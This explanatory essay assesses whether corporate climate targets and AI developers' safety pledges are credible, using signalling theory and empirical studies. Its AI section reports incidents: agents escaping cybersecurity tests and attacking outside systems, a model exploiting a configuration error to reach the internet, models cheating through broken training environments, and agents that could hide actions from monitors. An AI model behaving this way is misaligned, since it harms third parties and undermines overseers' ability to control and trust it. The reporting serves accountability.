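In a country without a carbon price, the same target could matter a great deal. Suppose customers and investors judge the manufacturer by its promise, so each unit of emissions it removes is worth $30 in sales and reputation. It again removes 30 units, this time because of the target. An analyst who compared it with an identical company that faced a carbon price but had no target would find emissions of 70 at both, and might wrongly conclude that targets achieve nothing.

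Regulation produces a case in between. Suppose the law requires the manufacturer to remove 40 units, some cheap and some expensive, and the remaining 60 still cost anything from nothing to $100 each to remove. If each cut is again worth $30 to the manufacturer, it will remove the cheapest 30% of the remaining units, or 18.

| Policy where the manufacturer operates | Emissions without the target | Emissions with the target | Cut due to the target |
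|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Carbon price of $30 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Law requiring a cut of 40 units | 60 | 42 | 18 |

Under the regulation, the manufacturer can report a 58% cut, the largest of the three, even though its target contributed less than it would have with no policy.

The zero in the table depends on Aldy and colleagues' assumption that the carbon price and the company's own benefit overlap, so that only the larger of the two counts. If customers rewarded each cut with $30 on top of the $30 saved in carbon charges, the manufacturer would gain $60 from each cut and would cut more than it would under the carbon price alone. Which assumption is right depends on whether customers and investors reward cuts that the law already makes profitable.

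Some companies seem to set goals that follow the law. Many companies use an internal carbon price, a notional charge on emissions that guides their investments. Aldy and colleagues list several that copy it from a price they already face, such as the chip maker GlobalFoundries, which uses Singapore's carbon tax. Copying the price adds little to the incentive a company already has. Other companies, including many American electric utilities, have set targets where they face no carbon price. But most US states require utilities to use some renewable power, and federal tax credits have subsidised it, so an analyst would have to separate the effects of those policies from the effect of the target.

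A company can also reach its goal just by following general trends. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) reports that in a sample of about 1,600 large companies, emissions per unit of revenue fell by about 25% on average between 2019 and 2023, while total emissions fell by about 7%. A company that had pledged in 2019 to cut its emissions per unit of revenue by 20% would have succeeded by matching the average. Some of that cut could have come from higher prices alone, which raise revenue without changing emissions.

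### Companies that were already different

Dietz and Hastreiter also examined which companies set net-zero targets. They used a list of about 2,000 companies, mostly in high-emission industries, compiled by the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), an investor-led project. TPI chooses the companies itself, so the list isn't limited to companies that volunteer. It also records whether each company has adopted climate management practices such as making a board member responsible for climate policy or linking executives' pay to climate performance.

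Companies that already had more of these practices were more likely to set a net-zero target. Within a sector, each additional practice, out of the 13 that Dietz and Hastreiter counted, was associated with a rise of about 2.7 percentage points in the chance of announcing a target the following year. They also calculated a score that gives more weight to the rarer, more demanding practices, and future adopters scored about 50% higher on it than other companies.

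After controlling for sector and year, Dietz and Hastreiter found that company size, emissions and management practices together explained only about 5% of the variation in which companies set targets. Better-managed companies were more likely to set one, but many others did too.

The evidence on how past emissions relate to climate targets is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that companies were more likely to have SBTi-validated targets if they were larger, more profitable and better rated on environmental performance, and less likely if they had higher emissions. Dietz and Hastreiter found that, within a sector, companies with higher total emissions were more likely to adopt net-zero targets. The two samples cover different industries and kinds of target. On this evidence, a target is a better sign of how a company manages climate issues than of how much it emits.

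Selection can also depend on a company's earlier conduct. Sun and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim found that companies with a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets were more likely to seek SBTi validation. Giesekam and colleagues noticed the same year that companies had met many SBTi targets in the same year SBTi approved them. A company can hardly plan, pay for and complete a large emissions cut in a few months, so at least some of these targets probably described work already well advanced.

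For this reason, a simple comparison of companies with and without pledges is weak evidence of a pledge's effect. SBTi has reported that companies with validated targets cut their emissions more between 2015 and 2021 than companies without them. The report may be accurate and useful to an investor choosing between companies, but it doesn't show that the target or its validation caused any of the difference.

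Selection can also become weaker evidence over time. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental performance than those that set them early. The researchers suggest that the later companies had seen how little happened to those that missed their targets, and that some may have announced targets without intending to meet them. Whatever the reason, an outsider could learn more from a target announced when few companies had one than from one announced after most competitors had set theirs.

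### What changed after companies adopted net-zero targets

To separate the effect of net-zero targets from selection, Dietz and Hastreiter paired companies that had adopted them with similar companies that had not yet done so. They matched the companies on market value, total emissions, emissions per unit of revenue, the weighted management score, region and broad sector, which gave a sample of 906 companies. After matching, the average management scores were almost the same, at 1.75 for adopters and 1.73 for the others.

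They then applied difference-in-differences, following each company before and after the year it announced a target. If adopters' emissions fell from 100 to 88 while those of their matches fell from 100 to 91, the estimated effect would be a cut of 3 units. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had adopted a target. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, and for emissions they did.

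After adoption, the estimated effects on both total emissions and emissions per unit of revenue were mostly below zero. The estimated drop in total emissions was clearest two to three years after the announcement. But the 95% confidence intervals included zero in every year, so the data are compatible with either a modest cut or no cut.

Dietz and Hastreiter repeated the analysis with TPI's more careful measure, which compares emissions with physical output, such as tonnes of steel, and includes the Scope 3 emissions that matter most in each industry. The estimated cuts were larger, and they were statistically significant for companies that adopted targets in 2021 and 2022. But this measure covers only about 200 companies, which is too few for matching, so some of the difference could come from selection.

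Management practices might change sooner than emissions, because a company can revise its planning in a year but may need a decade to replace a steelworks. The results depend on the practices:

- **Basic practices.** On a simple count of practices, adopters gained no ground on their matches. On TPI's scale of management levels they had fallen behind by the third year. The explanation seems to be that companies without targets were catching up, as practices such as publishing a climate policy and disclosing emissions became standard.
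- **Demanding practices.** On the score that favours rarer practices, adopters pulled ahead, and their lead grew after adoption. The gains were mainly in strategy, which includes planning for different climate scenarios and using an internal carbon price.

The lead in demanding practices began to appear in the year before adoption. A company preparing to announce a target may improve its planning first, in which case the early gains result from the decision to set the target. Or a change of strategy may have led to both the better planning and the target, in which case the announcement itself had no effect.

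Comparing companies by adoption year does not settle the matter. The early gains came mainly from companies that adopted in 2021, and Dietz and Hastreiter found no clear sign of them among later adopters. But the gains after adoption were largest among companies that had announced targets in 2020, and the management data start in 2019, too late to check whether these companies were already improving faster than their matches.

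Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that net-zero targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". In their view, a target tends to formalise a change of direction already under way. The evidence against immediate transformation is stronger than the evidence against mere symbolism. The emissions results are consistent with no effect. The management data come from public documents, so a company could raise its score partly by describing its planning more fully. A company that discloses an internal carbon price may also ignore it when deciding what to build.

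A lack of early cuts does not prove bad faith either. A company that never intends to reach net zero will not cut its emissions, but a sincere company may also hold off while it waits for cheaper technology or clearer government policy. An outsider could not tell the two apart by their emissions in the first few years. Delay adds to warming even when the company is sincere, because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time and not just on the level reached in 2050.

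### Targets validated by SBTi

SBTi targets should be an easier test because they include nearer-term goals and must meet a common standard. Sun and colleagues compared 377 companies that had adopted them with 377 matched companies, using Scope 1 and 2 emissions data from 2011 to 2021.

In Sun and colleagues' simplest comparison, adopters' emissions were about 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, a statistically significant difference. After they adjusted for changes in each company's revenue, workforce, profit margin and environmental rating, the estimate fell to about 8.5% and just missed the usual threshold for significance, with a 95% interval from a cut of about 16% to roughly no change. Stricter matching, which kept only 172 adopters, gave a statistically significant cut of about 9%. They found no significant effect on emissions relative to revenue or to industry peers.

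The estimated cut grew over time, reaching about 52% in the fifth year after adoption. Only six companies had been in the scheme that long, so one or two unusual cases could have produced that figure. Sun and colleagues also found larger cuts after adoption among the 20% or 25% of companies that already had the lowest emissions in their industries. With narrower definitions of this group, the difference was not significant in the main sample.

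Other researchers have found similarly mixed results. Freiberg and colleagues found that companies invested more in carbon projects after adopting SBTi targets. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies that had committed to such targets did not necessarily do better on direct emissions, although their sample included companies whose targets SBTi had not yet approved. Dietz and Hastreiter review recent difference-in-differences studies and describe strong selection and limited average effects in the short term.

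### What an imprecise estimate can rule out

"No significant effect" is easy to misread as "no effect". For example, in a small analysis, Aldy and colleagues followed 257 American factories and refineries in heavy industry, owned by 35 companies, from 2011 to 2023. They compared each plant's emissions before and after its owner set a target, using plants whose owners never set one as the comparison group. Emissions were 0.25% lower after a target, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% lower to about 7% higher.

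Suppose targets lead companies to cut an extra 1% a year, so that after four years a plant's emissions are 4% lower than they would have been. A study with this much noise would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant effect, even though the cuts would add up to a good deal over twenty years.

If targets had lowered emissions at these plants by 15%, a study of this precision would almost certainly have detected it. So even an imprecise estimate can be evidence against a company's claim that its target led to a large cut. That holds only if the comparison is fair, and Aldy and colleagues warn that their figures do not show cause and effect. For example, a company might set a target just when it expects its plants to become busier, which would hide a real cut.

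Neither the estimate from Sun and colleagues nor the one from Aldy and colleagues is statistically significant, but they support different conclusions. The SBTi estimate suggests a worthwhile cut, and its confidence interval only just includes zero. The estimate for heavy industry is centred almost exactly on zero. A reader who began with an open mind should find a moderate effect somewhat more likely after the SBTi study, and a large effect unlikely after the heavy industry study, at least in those industries.

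All of these figures are averages. If one company in five cut its emissions by an extra 15% because of its target and the other four changed nothing, the average effect would be 3%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most of these studies. The target would still be a serious commitment at that one company. To use this, an outsider would need a way to recognise that company when it announces its target, years before its emissions figures can show whether the the target made a difference.

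## Cheap talk and costly signals

An announcement helps outsiders identify sincere companies only if insincere ones would find it harder to make. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. A costly signal is an act that a company without the claimed intention would find too expensive to imitate.

### When a pledge separates companies

Suppose announcing an emissions target brings any company $10 million in sales and goodwill. A committed manufacturer has already planned the cuts, so the pledge adds only $2 million in measuring and reporting costs. An uncommitted one must either buy equipment it doesn't want or pay the penalty for breaking its word. If the cheaper option would cost $15 million, it will stay silent, and customers can tell the two companies apart. If nobody punishes broken pledges, it can announce the target for the same $2 million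 and then ignore it. Both companies will then pledge, so the pledges won't help customers tell which one is committed.

An act is stronger evidence if it would hurt a pretending company much more than an honest one. Both manufacturers would pay for a $5 million advertising campaign to gain $10 million. Publishing monthly meter readings costs almost nothing, but a company whose emissions are secretly rising has a strong reason to avoid it.

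Jiang and colleagues found that companies were rewarded for announcing emissions targets and faced no detectable average penalty for missing them. Since the penalty seems small, we can expect many uncommitted companies to pledge.

Suppose 100 of 200 companies are committed, and all 100 make a pledge. If 90 of the uncommitted companies also pledge, 100 of the 190 pledges are sincere. Seeing a company pledge should then raise an outsider's estimate that it is committed only from 50% to about 53% (100/190). If the penalty for breaking a pledge were so heavy that only 20 uncommitted companies made one, the estimate would rise to about 83% (100/120).

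If *p* is the probability of commitment before the pledge and *q* is the share of uncommitted companies that would make it, the probability afterwards is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). The result depends heavily on *p*. An outsider who gives a company a 10% chance of being committed should raise that estimate to 36% after a pledge that 20% of uncommitted companies would make.

The assumption that every committed company pledges is too strong, as the California wineries that played down their organic methods show. If 60 of the 100 committed companies and 20 of the 100 others pledge, a pledge raises the probability that a company is committed from 50% to 75%. A silent company still has a one in three chance of being committed.

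### Measuring cheap talk in climate reports

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured cheap talk as the share of a company's climate commitments that are imprecise. A promise to "work towards a low-carbon future" would count as imprecise, unlike a promise to cut Scope 1 emissions by 30% between 2015 and 2025. They adapted ClimateBERT, a language model specialised in text about climate, to find and classify the commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. The reports came from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large listed companies in developed countries.

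Companies targeted by the investor coalition Climate Action 100+, which presses companies on climate, produced less cheap talk, according to IPE, a trade magazine for pension investors. Bingler and colleagues found that voluntary disclosure frameworks did not reduce cheap talk in the same way. This fits the signalling argument, because a company can endorse a reporting framework and still write vaguely, but a large shareholder can ask what a vague promise means. However, the investors chose which companies to press, so those companies may already have differed from the rest.

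Cheap talk was also associated with higher emissions growth and greater reputational risk. An investor screening thousands of reports can therefore treat vague commitments as a reason to look more closely. The correlation is much weaker evidence about any one company, because a precise promise is not necessarily a costly signal. A chief executive who will retire in 2030 can promise to cut emissions 43% by 2045 at no personal risk. A committed company may write vaguely because its lawyers fear being sued over a missed figure, or because its engineers don't yet know which technology will work. Precise wording makes a false promise risky only if someone later compares it with the results. Once investors reward precise wording, any company can hire a writer to supply it.

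*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to analyse corporate climate narratives and found that 86.5% of companies in its sample stated an explicit commitment. This suggests that such a statement now does little to distinguish one company from another. If half the companies were really committed and all of those said so, hearing a commitment should raise an outsider's estimate that a company is really committed from 50% to only 58%. Of the companies that stated no commitment, 42.9% still gave specific disclosures, so some may be describing real work without promising anything.

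### Pauses after incidents and a shelved release

AI developers took several expensive steps in 2026 that they described as safety measures. How much these steps reveal about the companies' intentions depends on whether a developer that cared only about profit would have taken them too.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's governance, counted over 17,000 individual actions in the attack, which took place over a weekend. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced the pause in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned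 run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI also had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

A month later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

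OpenAI says the pauses were expensive and that it used the time well. It reported that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the activity being monitored. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming.

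A purely commercial company would probably have paused too. If its agents are breaking into other companies' systems, it faces lawsuits and lost customers, and it can't be sure its own secrets are safe. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. By early October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, and in November California sued OpenAI. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI had already made commitments to state attorneys general covering this kind of safety decision. If so, the pause was partly an obligation. If 80 out of 100 uncommitted developers would have paused in OpenAI's position, the pause should raise an outsider's confidence that OpenAI is committed from 50% to about 56%. The 80 is a guess, but it would have to be far lower for the pause to be strong evidence.

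An earlier decision is a little more informative. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI found those failures itself, but it published the account in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, when it had good reason to look careful.

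METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses in its internal monitoring (Reuters, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI told them it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

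In late September the Wall Street Journal reported, via Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned in the meantime, which could be a large sum. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and few businesses would want it in their systems. OpenAI would have sent a clearer signal by holding back a model that did exactly what customers asked but was dangerous to other people. Because the tests were internal, outsiders can't judge whether a less cautious company would have released the model.

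The same difficulty applies to Anthropic. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its Claude models had earlier escaped from cybersecurity tests into outside organisations' systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later blamed such incidents partly on poor filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A broken environment can teach a model to cheat, which makes it both less safe and less useful to customers. Anthropic lost some weeks of training in those environments, but a company interested only in selling a reliable product would also have wanted to repair them.

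### Offers to let outside evaluators in

Letting outsiders inspect a developer comes closer to the theoretical ideal, because the risk depends on what they will find. Every developer that admits evaluators risks leaking trade secrets, but a careless one also risks having its failures published, so it has more reason to refuse. Any limit on what evaluators may see or publish reduces that extra risk, which makes agreeing to an inspection weaker evidence that a developer is careful.

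Before the offers, outsiders worked under tight control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Their job would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He also promised that Anthropic would not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The Guardian's *We must slow the pace* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman replied, "we will do the same".

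These promises were easy to make, and Altman would have drawn attention by refusing. During the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms METR obtained at Anthropic in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms OpenAI agreed with four assessors on 16 November.

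| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate task |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the task |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
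| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Apollo will publish two reports, subject to redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its agreements give assessors "deep access" that will let them find failures the company had not anticipated. The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and training data.

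Critics agree that the work is worth doing but dispute that it fulfils Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though such checks were a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees that autumn. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an assessor.

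Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker than the one with METR. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

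A developer not motivated by safety could still find the offer attractive. Reuters observes that AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to make the technology safe without slowing it down, so letting in a few researchers may be an easy alternative to regulation. Both companies had also promised an outside auditor under the White House Accord.

For this reason, the final terms are better evidence than the September promises. Suppose every careful developer would make the promise and accept the terms METR obtained at Anthropic, while 90 of 100 careless developers would make the promise but only 40 would accept the terms. An outsider who initially thinks a developer is 50% likely to be careful should raise that estimate to 53% if it makes the promise and 71% if it signs the terms. These shares are invented, but if careless developers have anything to hide, fewer of them must be willing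 to accept the terms than to make the promise.

There is some evidence that the access is real. In their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and were able to publish that finding. However, they agreed to publish only a broad summary of the 61-page report they gave OpenAI, and they could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. METR has also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before the September pledge, so we can't tell from these reviews alone what the new access has added.

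### Anthropic's delayed training run

In September Infobae complained that Anthropic had committed on its own only to being watched and had made slowing down depend on others. Amodei partly answered this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken by itself. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says the delay is six weeks or more and is meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

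Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

Even a hostile article, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October. However, Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the lost time. Amodei also said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If so, the delay can't be explained by a safety incident, the explanation that weakens OpenAI's pauses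 as evidence.

Anthropic had a different reason to want good publicity. It had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptical case in detail. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to proceed. Meanwhile, it kept releasing the products that earn money, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing.

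Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. Because a company can face legal penalties for lying in a prospectus, the blog's author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing makes an invented delay unlikely, but it doesn't establish the motive. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article, cites Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down suits the developers financially. Each new model costs far more than the last, and investors can see a path to profit more easily if the spending slows.

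Anthropic's shares were up about 7% on the morning of the essay, according to Tech Trenches, and 16% for the day, according to UA.News. This rise does not show whether the delay was a sacrifice, because other events may have contributed to it. MSCI added the company to its indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, and a broker began covering the shares with a favourable rating.

An earlier decision may be better evidence of commitment. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay began well before the Hugging Face attack and the share offering, so neither can explain it. It would be a costly signal if the model was otherwise ready to sell and Anthropic waited for safety reasons, but outsiders are relying mainly on Anthropic for both points.

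With the access of an internal risk team, METR's six employees at Anthropic may be able to check the current delay by looking for the original schedule, the security work done since and the date pretraining begins. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. If the security work is unfinished by then and a rival has just released a better model, waiting would be much harder for a company without safety motives to imitate.

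## Pledges revised or dropped before they bind

Companies can avoid breaking a pledge by revising or dropping it before the deadline. Suppose 100 manufacturers pledge in 2020 to cut their emissions by 40% by 2030. In 2028, 20 of them drop the target and 30 lower it to 20%. By 2030, 40 of the 50 that kept the original target have met it, and 24 of the 30 that lowered theirs have met the new one. None of the 50 companies that dropped or lowered the target has cut its emissions by 40%.

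Of the 80 companies with targets in force in 2030, 64 met them, a success rate of 80%. The rate falls to 40% if we count all 100 companies that set targets in 2020 and judge them by what they promised then. A customer who chose a supplier in 2020 because of its target needs the 40% figure.

### Five ways to change a pledge

The table shows what a manufacturer might do with a pledge to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 40% by 2030.

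| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Replacement | It swaps the target for one of a different kind, such as a 50% cut in emissions per tonne of product |
| Weakening | It lowers the target to 25%, or stops counting the electricity it buys |
| Postponement | It keeps the 40% and moves the deadline to 2035 |
| Silent removal | It stops mentioning the target |
| Open withdrawal | It announces that it has given the target up |

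Companies often combine these. A replacement can be an improvement, such as a move from an intensity target to an absolute one. Aldy and colleagues found that 26% of US companies that announced intensity targets later announced an absolute one.

Weakening or postponing a pledge can be legitimate when the company has learned something it could not have known at the start, such as that a new type of furnace does not work at full scale. Even then, total emissions end up higher than if the company had kept the original pledge. If the manufacturer cuts steadily from 100 units a year to 60, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2035 adds 100 units to its total emissions by 2035, as much as it emitted in all of 2020.

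A company that openly withdraws a pledge gives up the goal but leaves readers with correct beliefs. Silently removing the pledge is the hardest to defend, and this happened to almost a third of the 2020 targets that Jiang and colleagues followed. A company with a good reason for dropping a target could give that reason, and until it does, people may go on relying on the old promise.

### How often companies revise their targets

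A database published in September 2026 lets outsiders follow these changes. It records what companies promised, when, and how the pledges changed, according to *Harvard launches tool tracking corporate climate targets in U.S. public markets* (2026) from the Salata Institute, Harvard University's centre for climate research.

Using the database they built, Aldy and colleagues found that 83% of companies with emissions targets had revised one early. About 15% of the revisions raised ambition, 42% lowered it and 44% kept it the same. Salvador (2026) reports in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* that Harvard's launch announcement gives the same breakdown. She points out that the 83% is a share of companies and the other figures are shares of revisions, so it would be wrong to say that 42% of companies weakened their targets.

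Research assistants collected the data from companies' annual reports, regulatory filings and sustainability reports from 2000 to 2024. They recorded a statement as a measurable target only if it was about the future and specified the type of target, an amount and a year. For a subset of companies, two assistants worked separately and then reconciled their entries. The team later used language models to build a second database from the same kinds of documents, investigated every mismatch between the two, and emailed each company its own entries to correct. A "midstream" revision is any update to an active target before its target year.

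The ambition figures measure only the target's level, not its date. A company that moves the deadline for a 40% cut from 2030 to either 2035 or 2028 has kept its level. Aldy and colleagues write that companies often "advance" the target year, especially when they keep the level. If "advance" means an earlier deadline, many of the 44% became more demanding. A company that replaces an 80% cut by 2050 with a 50% cut by 2030 has lowered the level but must act sooner.

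Many targets run for a decade or more, which makes the 83% less damning. A company with a 16% chance each year of revising a ten-year target would have about an 83% chance of revising it at some point. Many companies also have several targets at once, which gives them more chances to revise one.

The direction of the changes is more worrying, because nearly three in four of the revisions that altered a pledge's level lowered it. The accounting firm PwC reported roughly the opposite in 2025, with 37% of companies raising their ambition and 16% scaling back. But PwC counted companies rather than revisions, and it covered a short recent period. It also relied on CDP's questionnaire, and the companies that still fill it in may be the more committed ones.

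The number of companies in the Harvard database with climate targets also fell, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024. Some of that drop may come from companies not renewing expired targets rather than abandoning targets early.

### Climate retreats since 2024

In *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, Tatlow (2026) compared companies' current targets with earlier versions recorded by Net Zero Tracker. Four of her cases show that companies can change their targets substantially while keeping their wording calm.

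| Company | Earlier target | New position | How it disclosed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 2024 | Cut net carbon intensity by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 | 15–20% by 2030, nothing for 2035 | Small print on page 49 of a report, beside the old targets |
| HSBC, 2025 | Net zero in its operations, travel and supply chain by 2030 | A 40% cut by 2030, net zero by 2050 | A web page that said it had "revisited" the target |
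| UBS, 2025 | A target due in 2025 | The same target due in 2035 | Page 44 of a report, with the word "replaced" |
| Tractor Supply, 2024 | Several climate targets | None | The fifth item in a list of five changes |

The top of Shell's new 15–20% range is its old target. The company can therefore say that a 20% cut is still possible, but a 15% cut, which would have missed the old target, now counts as a success. Volvo made the same kind of change when it lowered its 2030 target from 75% to 65–75% and called this an adjustment.

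Tractor Supply, an American chain of farm and garden shops, made the most complete retreat and described it most plainly, saying it would "withdraw our carbon emission goals". Wells Fargo listed its targets for value-chain emissions as "discontinued" in a drop-down section of its website while the banks' net-zero alliance was falling apart. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* quotes the bank's explanation that it would "meet clients where they are".

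Some companies blame governments when they drop or expect to miss a pledge. Aldy and colleagues report that TotalEnergies said it would not go ahead with a net-zero transition plan because current policies were too weak to meet the Paris goals. Walmart also pointed to governments, among others, but it kept its 2025 target and warned that it would probably miss it, so anyone could still compare the result with the promise.

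Companies are likely to change more of their targets. The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026) reports that only 24% of surveyed sustainability executives were fully confident that their companies would meet their goals. When asked what would lead them to delay or adjust a target, 55% named cost or return on investment, 45% named changing regulation and 37% named whether the technology was ready. Andrew Jones, who wrote the underlying report, argues that "recalibration isn't automatically a rollback" and can reflect a more realistic view of what a goal requires.

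A revised target can be more informative than an unrealistic one, but some reasons for revising are better than others. A company can't know in 2020 whether a new furnace will work in 2030, but it does know that cutting emissions costs money. If cost alone explains the change, the company either made its promise without working out how much it would cost or has since decided it would rather spend the money on something else.

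Outsiders will miss many of these changes. To check their database, Aldy and colleagues had a language model search articles in three business newspapers from 2005 to 2023. It found climate or environmental coverage of 374 companies but identified emissions targets at only 27 of them. The companies' own reports showed targets at another 301. The model may have overlooked some articles, but a newspaper that never reported a target is unlikely to report a change to it.

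### Rising emissions at Microsoft and Google

An unchanged target can be misleading too. In January 2020 Microsoft pledged to become carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. Its 2024 sustainability report showed total emissions 29.1% higher in the 2023 financial year than in 2020. Scope 1 and 2 emissions had fallen by 6.3%, but Scope 3 emissions, the bulk of the total, had risen by 30.9%. Microsoft attributed the rise to emissions from making the steel, concrete, servers and chips for new data centres.

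In its 2025 report, Microsoft gave a smaller figure, 23.4%, for the increase in its total emissions since 2020. It presented this as modest compared with the 71% rise in its revenue and the 168% rise in its energy use. Emissions had fallen considerably relative to both, but Microsoft's pledge was about total emissions, which were still well above their 2020 level.

Google had pledged to reach net zero by 2030, but it reported that its emissions in 2023 were 48% higher than in 2019. It attributed the rise to its data centres' electricity use and emissions from its supply chain.

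Both companies joined the White House commitments on AI safety in 2023, the year these figures describe. They went ahead with expanding AI and cloud computing when it conflicted with their climate pledges. Microsoft charges its own divisions an internal fee for carbon, which Aldy and colleagues list at $15 a tonne, or $100 for air travel. For a data centre that emits a million tonnes, the fee would be $15 million, too little to change the plans for a project that costs billions.

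This is only weak evidence about how the same companies will treat safety. Microsoft's customers bear almost none of the harm from its emissions, but they would notice an AI agent that damaged their systems. On the other hand, outsiders could see for years from Microsoft's reported tonnes of emissions that it was moving away from its pledge, and safety frameworks have no comparable figure.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

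Anthropic has revised its main safety pledge more often than most companies revise a climate target. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

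In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by restating a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

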